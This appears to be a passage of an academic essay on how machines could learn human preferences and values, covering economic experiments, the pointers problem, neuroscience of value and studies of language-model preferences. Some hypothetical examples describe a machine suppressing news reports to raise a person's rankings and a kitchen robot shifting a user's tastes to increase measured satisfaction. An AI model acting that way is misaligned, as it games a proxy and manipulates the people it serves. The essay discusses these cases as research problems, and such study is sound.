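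In some of the questions about standard theory, people chose between a sure prize and an 80 per cent chance of a bigger one, and then between a 25 per cent chance of the first prize and a 20 per cent chance of the bigger one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so a person who maximises expected utility should choose the same prize each time. Many people take the sure prize and then switch to the bigger one. Both copies of the AI predicted people who made such switches less accurately, but the copy given instructions lost more accuracy. Among people who never switched, there was no significant difference between instructions and choices. Each further switch, up to four, widened the gap by about 1.5 points, so choices beat instructions by the most for the people furthest from standard theory. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they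 can act on but find hard to put into words.

The choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, the instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People didn't know which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

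These results support learning from choices, but their measure of success is what people chose next. If someone wrote "don't let me gamble for the big prize" and then gambled, her instructions would count as bad, even though they might have described what she wanted better than her choice did. Ellis and Huang point out that temptation or a wish to look good could make people's words differ from their choices, and that it would then be unclear which to trust. We can mostly ignore this problem in lotteries for small sums, but not in Adam's shopping.

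### What a learner of patterns can do

A standard economic model with one number for each person's attitude to risk predicted 75 per cent of the new choices in the same experiment, about the same as the AI with the choices. So choices and a rough rule about how people make them can predict much of what someone will do in familiar circumstances. At a much larger scale, Rawat and Rust describe a project at Google Maps that used 110 million trips to learn what travellers want in a route, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

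A learner needs more than a copy of people's past behaviour to predict their choices in unfamiliar circumstances. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so records of what Danes bought contain little evidence about how they would respond to a low tax. Economists led by Kenneth Gillingham estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used the result to simulate a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol. They concluded that most people would be better off and that carbon dioxide emissions would fall. To make this prediction, the economists had to assume that drivers act rationally on stable preferences. A behaviourist can accept that assumption as a hypothesis about how people would choose.

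Serving people better than they serve themselves requires an assumption about which of their choices to trust, and a behaviourist can't supply it. Suppose many drivers take the ring road because they haven't heard about a new bridge. A system that learns from their trips will predict them very well, but it will conclude that the drivers dislike the bridge. If it then recommends the ring road to everyone, they may never find out about the bridge. To do better, somebody has to suspect that the drivers are mistaken and suggest the bridge to a few of them. Their later trips will be informative only to someone who has already decided to trust the choices of drivers who know about the bridge over those of drivers who don't.

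## Learning values as states of the mind

Drivers who take the ring road because they haven't heard about a new bridge still want to get home quickly. A system that modelled what they want and believe, instead of copying their trips, could suggest the bridge. But it would have to identify what their wants are about. That is easy for getting home quickly, which a clock can measure, but harder for most of what people care about.

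### What people's values are about

Wentworth described this difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. In his main example, adapted here to Ana, a machine shows her pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The machine hasn't yet learned that this matters, so it doesn't point it out, and she usually ranks those worlds as highly as the others. Occasionally the pictures include a news report about mass graves, and she ranks that world low. The machine may infer that she dislikes news about mass graves. It could then raise her rankings as much by suppressing the reports as by preventing the killings.

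Ana ranks worlds by her estimate of how good each one is, but she wants the killings not to happen, whether or not she hears about them. She may never be able to check. Wentworth imagines paying a company to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the company left his name off, he would have lost something he cared about without ever finding out.

The machine could ask Ana to rank its possible actions instead, and she would surely reject "suppress the news". But she would have to foresee the consequences of every action, which would require an accurate model of the world and more thinking than anyone can do. She would also have to understand the actions, and genetic engineering might have meant nothing to someone who lived before modern science.

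Wentworth's explanation is that Ana's utility depends on latent variables in her own model of the world, such as whether a colleague is happy. Suppose her utility is

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂),

where X₁ is the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai and X₂ is what's in her cup. If nothing she does affects the stranger, f₁(X₁) is the same whichever drink she takes, so it cancels out of every comparison she makes. Someone who cared deeply about the stranger and someone who didn't care at all would behave identically. This would be true even if Ana were perfectly rational and the machine knew it, so it is a separate problem from not knowing people's biases.

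The machine also has its own model of the world. If it used Ana's model, it would share her mistakes. If it used its own, it would have to work out which of its variables, if any, correspond to hers. Some of her variables may have no match, as would happen if she cared about the happiness of ghosts. Others, such as "tree", should be easier to match because they are natural abstractions.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay proposed a way to combine Ana's values with a better model than hers. The proposal starts with a coarse model that contains only the distinctions her values depend on, such as "colleague happy" and "colleague unhappy", and lets r be the reward she attaches to each state. Every more detailed model comes with a map ι from its states to the coarse ones, and a detailed state s gets the reward r(ι(s)). The machine can then learn about hormones and facial muscles while still pursuing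 what Ana values. This shows that the goal makes sense, but the machine still has to learn the map. If it maps every smile to "colleague happy", it will give forced smiles the reward Ana attaches to a happy colleague.

### Reward signals as evidence

Ana may not know her own values either. People often say they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it, which suggests that they have beliefs about their values and can correct them. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask what evidence people use to correct these beliefs, since facts about how the world is don't seem to imply how it should be. They propose that people learn about their values from the brain's reward signals, such as its responses to a pleasant taste or a disgusting thought. On their account, a person's values are a structure in her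 mind, distinct from what she chooses, what she says she wants and how much pleasure she feels at any moment.

In their example, Ana tries escamoles, which are edible ant larvae, for the first time. She enjoys them, which is evidence that she values eating them. Then someone tells her what they are, and her disgust is evidence against that. Someone else tells her that they are healthy. This produces no reward signal, but it raises her estimate of how much she values eating them because she already believes that she values health. She then remembers that eating any insect would disgust her, so she gives her disgust less weight.

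Suppose Ana initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she values escamoles. If disgust is nine times as likely when she doesn't value a food as when she does, feeling disgusted lowers the chance to 10 per cent. If larvae instead disgust her 95 per cent of the time when she doesn't value them and 85 per cent of the time when she does, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

The companion essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, treats these values as real only to the extent that they compactly describe the reward signals, much as predicting the text of the Harry Potter books takes something like the concept of one boy. Suppose Ana eats each of ten foods 100 times, and each time the signal is either good or bad. If the signals have no pattern, recording them takes 1,000 bits. If she has a fixed verdict on each food and the signals match it nine times in ten, ten bits record the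 verdicts and about 470 more record the exceptions. If her signals had nothing to do with the food, recording verdicts would save nothing, and there would be no values to estimate. Wentworth and Lorell don't test which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could differ between food and, say, politics.

They use the same criterion to decide whether someone's values have changed. If Ana's signals differ consistently before and after she has a child, two valuations describe them better than one, so her values have changed. If she thought she wanted power but finds that she hates stepping on people, and would always have hated it, she was wrong about her values. A reader gave the example of rats that dislike intense salt until they are short of it and then seek it out. The rats' valuation of salt may have changed, or they may always have valued having the right amount in their bodies. The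 reply was that the right description is the one that compresses the signals better. But which description is shorter may depend on whether it can refer to the rat's salt level, so someone first has to choose what a valuation can be about.

Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose screen turns half blue. Viewers conclude that the television is faulty, and people likewise conclude that the drug has interfered with their reward signals. But some drug users say they like the drug and are glad to take it. One reader argued that whether someone disowns a craving depends on how she feels about being a person who pursues it, and that this feeling can have social causes. If so, something other than the signals shapes her judgment that a signal is faulty, and a machine can't simply adopt that judgment.

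Upbringing is a harder case. A child whose friends admire dutiful work may come to find it rewarding, while the same child with puzzle-loving parents might have come to prefer puzzles. On this account, either adult could have consistent signals and therefore real values. The account doesn't settle whether she would endorse how she got them. That matters if a machine can influence people's rewards, as with the kitchen robot that always offers tea first.

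A third reader imagined someone who loses all her reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore the old ones, so her values would be shaping her signals. The reply was that the brain also stores earlier estimates of value, which she could use to restore the signals. Similarly, a messaging service can rebuild a lost database from temporary copies, but the database is still normally the authority. This reply seems reasonable, though it means that a machine learning her values should look for the stored estimates as well as the signals.

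Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) defends a similar view. It compares reward signals to signals from the eye, which are evidence of distance but are not themselves distances. The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the right values from noisy signals if they are correct on average, but can fail if they are biased. If healthy eating is what matters to Ana but her reward signals respond to sugar, eating more doughnuts will only make her more confident in the wrong values. She might correct this by reading that a doughnut has 600 calories, which is a different kind of evidence.

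All these accounts assume that a reward signal counts in favour of whatever produced it. This assumption is reasonable, but simplicity can't justify it, just as simplicity can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs. The learner therefore has to make the assumption before it examines any signals.

### Definitions built on psychology

Sotala defines human values as concepts that people have come to link with reward and therefore value for their own sake. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* scores a situation by the rewards likely to follow from it. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of this function as *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. Someone assaulted on a particular street may come to fear that street, and the fear can spread to situations that lead to it. A low score in a value function similarly spreads back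 to earlier situations.

Learning why people value something helps a machine apply their values to new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners all the space above their land, until aeroplanes made this impractical. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A learner that had recorded only a preference for unlimited ownership would have had no basis for this change, but if it had also learned why people wanted to own land, it could have inferred that flights high overhead would barely affect them.

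Sotala also relies on evidence that wanting something and liking it involve different processes in the brain. He focuses on liking, because wanting without liking may be closer to compulsion. By that standard, Adam doesn't value the saucepans he buys and never enjoys. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture and accepts that his definition isn't yet specific enough to yield new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. Since people's values conflict, he would have the machine predict how they would resolve the conflicts on reflection, but the result might depend on which dilemma they considered first.

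De Font-Reaulx's earlier paper, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, asks how a machine could learn values that people never get to act on. Few of us have dealt with a scorpion in the bedroom, but we can confidently predict that a stranger wouldn't want one, because we assume that he values his health. In another example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu has a value of −100 to her and avoiding it has a value of 0, and she thinks that vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The value of vaccination to her is then

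(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6.

A vaccination that someone chooses would be worth nothing to her if she were already immune. A learner that had inferred from her choice that she simply likes vaccinations would keep offering them.

The paper leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because she believes smoking is harmless. A model of her values and beliefs could show that her mistake is in her beliefs, but her cigarette purchases alone could not. The machine's designers would still have to decide whether to serve her current wish or the one she would have if she knew the facts.

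### Looking for value in the brain

De Font-Reaulx says neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that minds calculate expected value in a single basic currency. If the brain stored a number for how much Ana values tea, a machine might be able to measure it directly.

The best-known evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, reported cells there whose activity encoded the value of different goods on a common scale. According to Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each juice was worth to the animal. Some cells responded to the value of one offer, some to the value of whatever the monkey chose, and some to which juice it chose. If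 a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a cell that encodes chosen value should respond equally whichever it chooses.

Human brain scans fit this picture. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 imaging studies and found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum mostly rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received an outcome. This held for money and for basic rewards. A later meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, found the strongest agreement across studies in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people stated what they would pay. But its studies used the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, and prices from that method often conflicted with people's choices in the experiments on preference reversals. A signal that rises with someone's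 stated price may therefore reflect how she constructs prices.

Recent research has tested more than whether neural activity correlates with choices. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, gave two macaques gambles that varied in the size and probability of the reward. The continuity axiom requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three gambles be exactly as good as the middle one. The monkeys' choices satisfied it. In a separate task, neurons in the amygdala responded equally to rewards that the monkeys had found equally good. These responses are hard to explain as a by-product of choosing, since the task involved no choices.

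Researchers have also intervened directly in the orbitofrontal cortex. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, electrical stimulation has established that neurons there influence choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no such effect from inactivating the medial part, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the evidence from lesions and inactivation as conflicting. That paper also notes that researchers have found value signals in several other regions. If the brain stores values, it may not store them in one place.

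Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain ordinarily uses values, by which they mean numbers on a scale that covers every good and doesn't depend on what else is available. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value should be an input to the comparison. They accept that some studies found more stable responses, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* says that the cells respond consistently regardless of the alternatives, so this remains in dispute.

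Valuable things also attract attention, cause arousal and prompt more vigorous movement, and any of these could produce a signal that correlates with value. Hayden and Niv therefore propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, their response to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should match their response to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had run this test.

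They also argue that animals can learn what to do without storing what each action is worth. In one common type of algorithm, actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The algorithm may end up always taking the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. A machine could not learn from these weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. In an experiment that fits this account, people learned which of two options paid out more often and which of two others lost less often. Later, they tended to choose the option that lost less often over the one that paid out less often, although the latter never led to a loss.

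Sripada (2026) replies in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that these algorithms still depend on a common scale while they learn, because total reward determines how far each weight moves. This is a good defence of the claim that value shapes behaviour, but it is less useful to a machine that examines Ana's brain while she chooses, because by then she may have kept the habit but not the numbers that produced it.

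Sripada also argues that people can value options on a common scale and still choose inconsistently. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates equally, one for personality and the other for work ethic, and chooses by whichever quality she is considering, so that each candidate wins half the time. If a third candidate who closely resembles the first then applies, the one with the work ethic still wins half the time, and the other two win a quarter each. The first candidate's chance has halved, even though the employer can use the same scale throughout. But if value works this way, a machine that measured it during one decision wouldn't have found a fixed ranking. Sripada accepts that people who use mental shortcuts don't calculate an overall value for each option, but he argues that they choose their shortcuts by value.

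There is good evidence that some brain signals rise and fall with what people and monkeys choose, and that some of these signals affect choices. There is much weaker evidence that the brain stores a number for value that stays the same across contexts. As *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) points out, these signals depend on expectations, reference points and mood, so strong activity in the striatum doesn't directly measure how well someone's life is going.

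### Signs that a learner has found the wrong state

A learner can't observe Ana's preference, but it can observe her choices, what she says, her disappointment or regret, and perhaps signals from her brain. The most useful evidence is often how these change when something else changes.

The machine in Wentworth's example could tell Ana that it had hidden a news report. If its model predicted that she would be content but she was horrified, it had learned what affects her estimate instead of what she values. Similarly, a machine that has inferred that Miriam likes vaccinations could tell her that this year's vaccine doesn't work. If she loses interest, it should look for a more basic value, such as her wish to avoid flu.

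A machine that measures brain signals could change which other drinks are available. If the signal for tea falls when a better drink becomes available, but Ana still says she likes tea as much as before, the signal probably reflects a comparison. The machine could also draw her attention to the tea. Hayden and Niv report that this can change people's preferences, and that when it does, activity also changes in brain regions linked with value. A machine that treated the signal as her value could then increase the signal by advertising, without giving her anything better to drink.

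These tests still depend on trusting some of Ana's responses over others. When she learns about the hidden report and is horrified, we take that reaction more seriously than her earlier contentment, and most people would agree. It is less clear which response to trust when a drug user stops taking a drug and no longer wants it, because he might want it again as soon as he took it.

A machine can't run any such test for the stranger in Mumbai, whom Ana will never affect or hear about. It could watch how she responds to news of other strangers, ask her whether she cares about people she will never meet, and assume her answer applies to this stranger.

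## What to learn when answers depend on the question

Suppose a machine has to choose one of two bets for Ana. The P-bet offers a likely small win, and the $-bet offers an unlikely large one. As in the reversal experiments, she picks the P-bet when asked to choose, but she prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. The machine could rank only those options on which her answers agree, or try to work out which answer was a mistake. Its designers could also decide that it should look for something other than her preferences.

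### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep the part of someone's choices that is free of conflict and draw no conclusion from the rest. They describe each choice by a menu X and an *ancillary condition* d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses, but that a planner acting on her behalf would ignore, such as the order of the options or a number she has just seen. C(X, d) contains whatever she is willing to choose from X under d. She *unambiguously chooses* x over y, written x P* y, if

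y is not in C(X, d), for every menu X that contains both x and y and every condition d.

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

To apply this to Ana, we have to decide whether pricing is a way of choosing between the bets. In the experiment by Tversky and colleagues it was, because people knew they would play either the bet they had picked or the bet they had priced higher. Under those rules Ana gets the P-bet when she picks and the $-bet when she prices. She chooses each bet in one of the two conditions while the other bet is available, so P* ranks neither above the other.

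If her prices commit her only to trades between a bet and money, she has made one choice between the bets, and P* ranks the P-bet higher because she chose it. Her choices between the $-bet and money can still conflict. She priced the $-bet at $5, so she would keep it rather than sell it for $3.50, but suppose that in a direct choice she would take $3.50 over either bet. Then $3.50 P* the P-bet, and the P-bet P* the $-bet, but P* doesn't rank $3.50 against the $-bet, so P* isn't always transitive.

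P* can never be cyclic, though. If A P* B, B P* C and C P* A, then someone offered all three couldn't choose any of them, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every finite menu. For example, Guala's car shopper takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Suppose she takes X when she sees all three cars. Then X P* Y and Y P* Z, but P* doesn't rank X and Z, because she has chosen each when the other was available. So nobody who traded according to P* could lose money by going around the circle.

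The main attraction of P* is that if she chooses something from a menu, under any condition that counts, P* ranks nothing else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property draws fewer distinctions than P*. Their method also needs no account of how she reached her choices, so a behaviourist can use it. Bernheim defends this feature on the grounds that the alternatives, inferring well-being from choices or measuring it directly, face serious conceptual difficulties.

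However, P* can leave many comparisons unranked. In the experiment with social security numbers, the average price for a keyboard ranged from $16 to $56. If the numbers could move a single student that far, P* would rank the keyboard above $15 and below $60 but would not rank it against $40, so it would not help a machine decide whether to buy her the keyboard at that price. The machine would still learn that she wants the keyboard more than the trackball if she chooses the keyboard whatever number she has seen.

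Sen's dinner guest is a worse case. He takes the larger apple at home but avoids the largest one at a party, so for any two apples, he sometimes takes the first when he could have the second, and sometimes the reverse. P* therefore ranks no apple above any other. But anyone who knows about manners can see that he likes large apples and doesn't want to be rude, and would hand him the largest one.

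Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude some choices, such as those made when someone was confused, and apply P* to the rest. They want an objective reason for each exclusion, but one often can't be found in the choices themselves. When Adam orders a film a week ahead but buys a saucepan in the shop, an analyst could argue for excluding either choice. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict and accept that patterns of choice can't settle it, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards.

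### Removing the mistakes

The more ambitious approach looks for the preference she would have acted on if nothing had gone wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this approach in much of behavioural economics. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, call a decision bad if the person would have decided otherwise with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

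Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned the idea into a calculation for doctors. A patient answered a survey about hypothetical treatments before she fell unconscious, and her answers conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to them, replaces its terms for loss aversion and distorted probabilities with the values that expected utility theory requires, and chooses for her with the corrected model. Suppose she values full health at 1, death at 0 and her present condition at 0.97, and her answers suggest she treats a 1 per cent risk of death as if it were 5 per cent. An operation has a 99 per cent chance of curing her and a 1 per cent chance of killing her. By her own weighting it is worth 0.95, so she would refuse it. After the correction it is worth 0.99, so the doctor operates. Whether he has done what she wanted depends on whether the 5 per cent was a miscalculation or an expression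 of how much she dreads dying in surgery.

Infante and colleagues object that the approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that keeps her from acting on them. But economists have never explained what kind of reasoning would give the inner agent those preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He can't learn from any of these how much he wants cake, so it's hard to see why the cake's position would stop affecting his choice.

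An experiment with coffee mugs shows the same gap. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so something seems to have gone wrong, but we can't tell whether $3.12 was too low or $7.12 was too high. Infante and colleagues contrast this with people who pick a more expensive tariff for the same energy, which is a mistake because everyone can agree that paying less is better.

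*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by redefining "rational". If rationality depends on whether someone's attitudes fit together, not on how she reasons, we can describe a coherent version of her preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner is already inside her. This seems to answer the complaint about the hidden agent. It doesn't tell us which valuation of the mug is correct, since someone who always valued it at $3.12 would be as coherent as someone who always valued it at $7.12.

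*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes the principle that real preferences don't depend on context from the principle that consumers are sovereign. The underlying conflict is between these two principles. Suppose Ana would refuse $5 for a mug she owned, but would choose $5 over the same mug if she didn't own it. If she has one real valuation of the mug, a planner must overrule one of these choices. If he overrules neither, he has to accept that whether the mug is worth more to her than $5 depends on whether she already owns it.

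### Different answers to the same question

So far, the answers have differed because the questions or circumstances did. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people the same question again. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks.

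When asked about the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the features were evenly split. At 20 per cent, two answers to the same question would differ about 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) if the departures were independent.

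Keswani and colleagues argue that this is more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. That isn't strong evidence, since a Boltzmann-rational person with fixed values also wavers most when two options are close. Better evidence is that when the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

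They also compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both in the less stable half with the 147 whose answers and models were both in the more stable half. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this was unavoidable, since no model can predict more than 80 per cent of the answers of someone who gives her usual answer only 80 per cent of the time. But for the less stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also got worse as the participants answered more questions. Random lapses would not make someone harder to predict over time, so this suggests that something about these people had changed.

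Choices alone don't show whether a machine should follow a change in how people decide. People whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out which features mattered to them. Both could produce the same choices, but a machine that decides who gets a kidney should presumably ignore the shortcuts and follow the considered view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers also need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging hypothetical cases over a few days, so we don't know how much doctors would waver, or how much anyone's answers would change over years.

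### A learner that moves its own target

The machine's actions might also change Ana's preferences, as with the kitchen robot that always offers her tea first. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. In 2024 Micah Carroll and others developed a kind of decision process in which the reward function is part of the state, so the machine's actions can change it. *Constructive Alignment* summarises and builds on their work.

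Suppose Ana now prefers coffee to tea, but would come to prefer tea if the robot brought it to her every day for a month. The table shows scores for the robot's possible actions, first by her current tastes and then by the tastes she would have after that month.

| What the robot does | Present tastes | Tastes after a month of tea |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she makes coffee | 7 | 5 |
| Brings her coffee | 8 | 6 |
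| Brings her tea | 6 | 9 |

If the robot maximises her satisfaction by whatever tastes she has at the time, it will bring tea, because she will end up at 9 instead of 8. By her present tastes, tea is the worst of the three options. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods already involve a choice about which preferences count, though it is usually implicit. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the preferences people showed before the machine did anything. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on their judgments afterwards, and recommender systems rely on immediate engagement.

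Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. In the table, the robot may bring coffee (8 against 7, and 6 against 5) but not tea, which is worse than doing nothing by her present tastes. The rule resembles P*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if Ana has a complete ranking under each ancillary condition, and each condition can occur with every menu, then x P* y exactly when all the rankings put x above y. Requiring unanimity has a similar drawback in both cases. If Ana might come to enjoy the walk to the kitchen, then bringing her coffee would be worse than doing nothing by those tastes, and the rule would allow the robot only to do nothing.

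*Constructive Alignment* would let the robot influence her, within limits. The robot estimates her well-being over the whole period and tries to increase it, subject to constraints on how it changes her:

- It shouldn't set her momentary wants against her goals and values.
- She should endorse the result at the end.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
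- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- When the robot is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint would be weak on its own. A robot that had converted Ana to tea would satisfy it, because by then she would be glad of the change. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this. Suppose that without the robot she would go on liking coffee one point more than tea, and that with the robot her liking for tea rises half a point a week. The gap from the baseline is then 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 over four weeks, which adds up to 5. A total budget of 4 would stop the robot in the fourth week, and a cap of 1.2 on the gap at any one time would stop it in the third. The proposal describes this cap as a limit on speed, but the formula limits distance, so the robot could still move her a full point in the first week.

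Designers also have to choose the baseline. For a kitchen robot, it might be having no robot, but for a teaching system the proposal suggests a human tutor. If someone is addicted, what she would have done alone is a bad baseline, and the proposal accepts that a machine may then need to intervene. The proposal also leaves the tolerances and the measure of distance open, so for now it only lists what designers would have to decide.

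### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties arise from treating preferences as basic. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that learns only the preferences will have no basis for deciding what to do when they conflict or change. If it learns that Ana prefers tea, it learns only that she ranks tea higher. People usually reason with *thick* concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which describe something as well as evaluating it.

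They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. In the road-safety problem, a respondent first evaluates each programme separately on lives saved and money spent. She then weighs these values against each other, if she can, and finally decides. Because the weighing can depend on context, the model can represent someone who would spend more to save a life when choosing than when filling in a missing number. It can also represent someone who can't weigh the two values at all, and whose preferences then have a gap that a utility function would fill with a number.

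Their target for a general-purpose assistant is a standard of good assistance, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant would admit that it might be wrong about what Ana wants. When she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was best, and it would let her values develop without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that developers already do something like this under another name. The people who compare answers for a language model usually judge how helpful or truthful an answer is, rather than what they want for themselves.

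Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to attempts to repair preference models. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. To tell these cases apart, economists must decide which conditions are ancillary or what counts as full information, and a preference ordering doesn't determine either. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes models that record both what someone values and why. An assistant using such a model might learn that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy rather than a longer life. Edelman and colleagues accept that these models are still mostly theoretical.

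Such models appear to be rare. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. Only 3 per cent gave what the reviewers considered a thick description.

These figures probably exaggerate how dominant preferences are across the field. The reviewers started from four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, so they were likely to find preferences. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. Pairs of reviewers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 53 per cent on whether its account was thick or thin.

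A defender of preferences can accept much of the criticism. On Hausman's account, a preference already takes in everything a person considers relevant, including her values, so the charge that preferences are thin applies only to how engineers record them. Gaps are no obstacle either, since P* is a ranking with gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that learning a reward function is reasonable for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. The good assistant they describe would still have to learn each user's preferences to help her.

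The defender can also ask how anyone would find out what a good assistant does, or what Ana means by health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train assistants on human judgments about good assistance, but those judgments are also answers to questions. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments about how happy they are depend on which part of life they are thinking about. Nobody has shown that judgments about values are steadier than choices between bets, so learning values instead of preferences may run into the same problem.

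The dispute hardly matters for the two bets, because both sides could approve of a machine that told Ana her answers conflict, showed her the odds and prizes side by side, and let her decide. It matters more when she isn't there to ask. If a machine has only a record of Ana choosing the honest answer in a hundred past cases, it has to guess which features of those cases to carry over to a new one. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty because it makes trust possible. If Ana gave that reason, the machine could use it to decide what to look for in the new case, provided that she would give the same reason if asked again.

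## Preferences of language models: choices, reports and internal states

Researchers now ask language models which tasks, outcomes and values they prefer. The answers are a useful test of the three notions because models are in some ways easier to study than people. Ana may repeat yesterday's answer to be consistent, but a model can answer the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, with the wording changed or the options reordered, and no answer can influence the next. Researchers can also record and change a model's internal activations as it reads and writes. This lets them alter a suspected preference and see whether choices and reports change too, which nobody can do precisely with Ana.

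None of this settles whether models are conscious, because a behaviourist can ascribe a preference from a pattern of choices alone, and a functionalist requires only a state that plays the right role.

### Rankings from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 models using 500 descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. They then combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent.

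To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues took random sets of three outcomes and checked whether a model's preferences among them formed a circle. A model choosing at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. They also answered more decisively than smaller models, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness.

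Memory might explain coherent arbitrariness in people, but it can't explain this result, because Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently. The consistency must come from something training left in the model. But they call these *stated* preferences, and no model received any of the outcomes it chose.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In three experiments, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work. Wang and colleagues define a revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another when the choice has consequences, which is close to Clarke's definition.

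They gave each option a score u and assumed that a model picks the first of two options with probability

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂ + α))).

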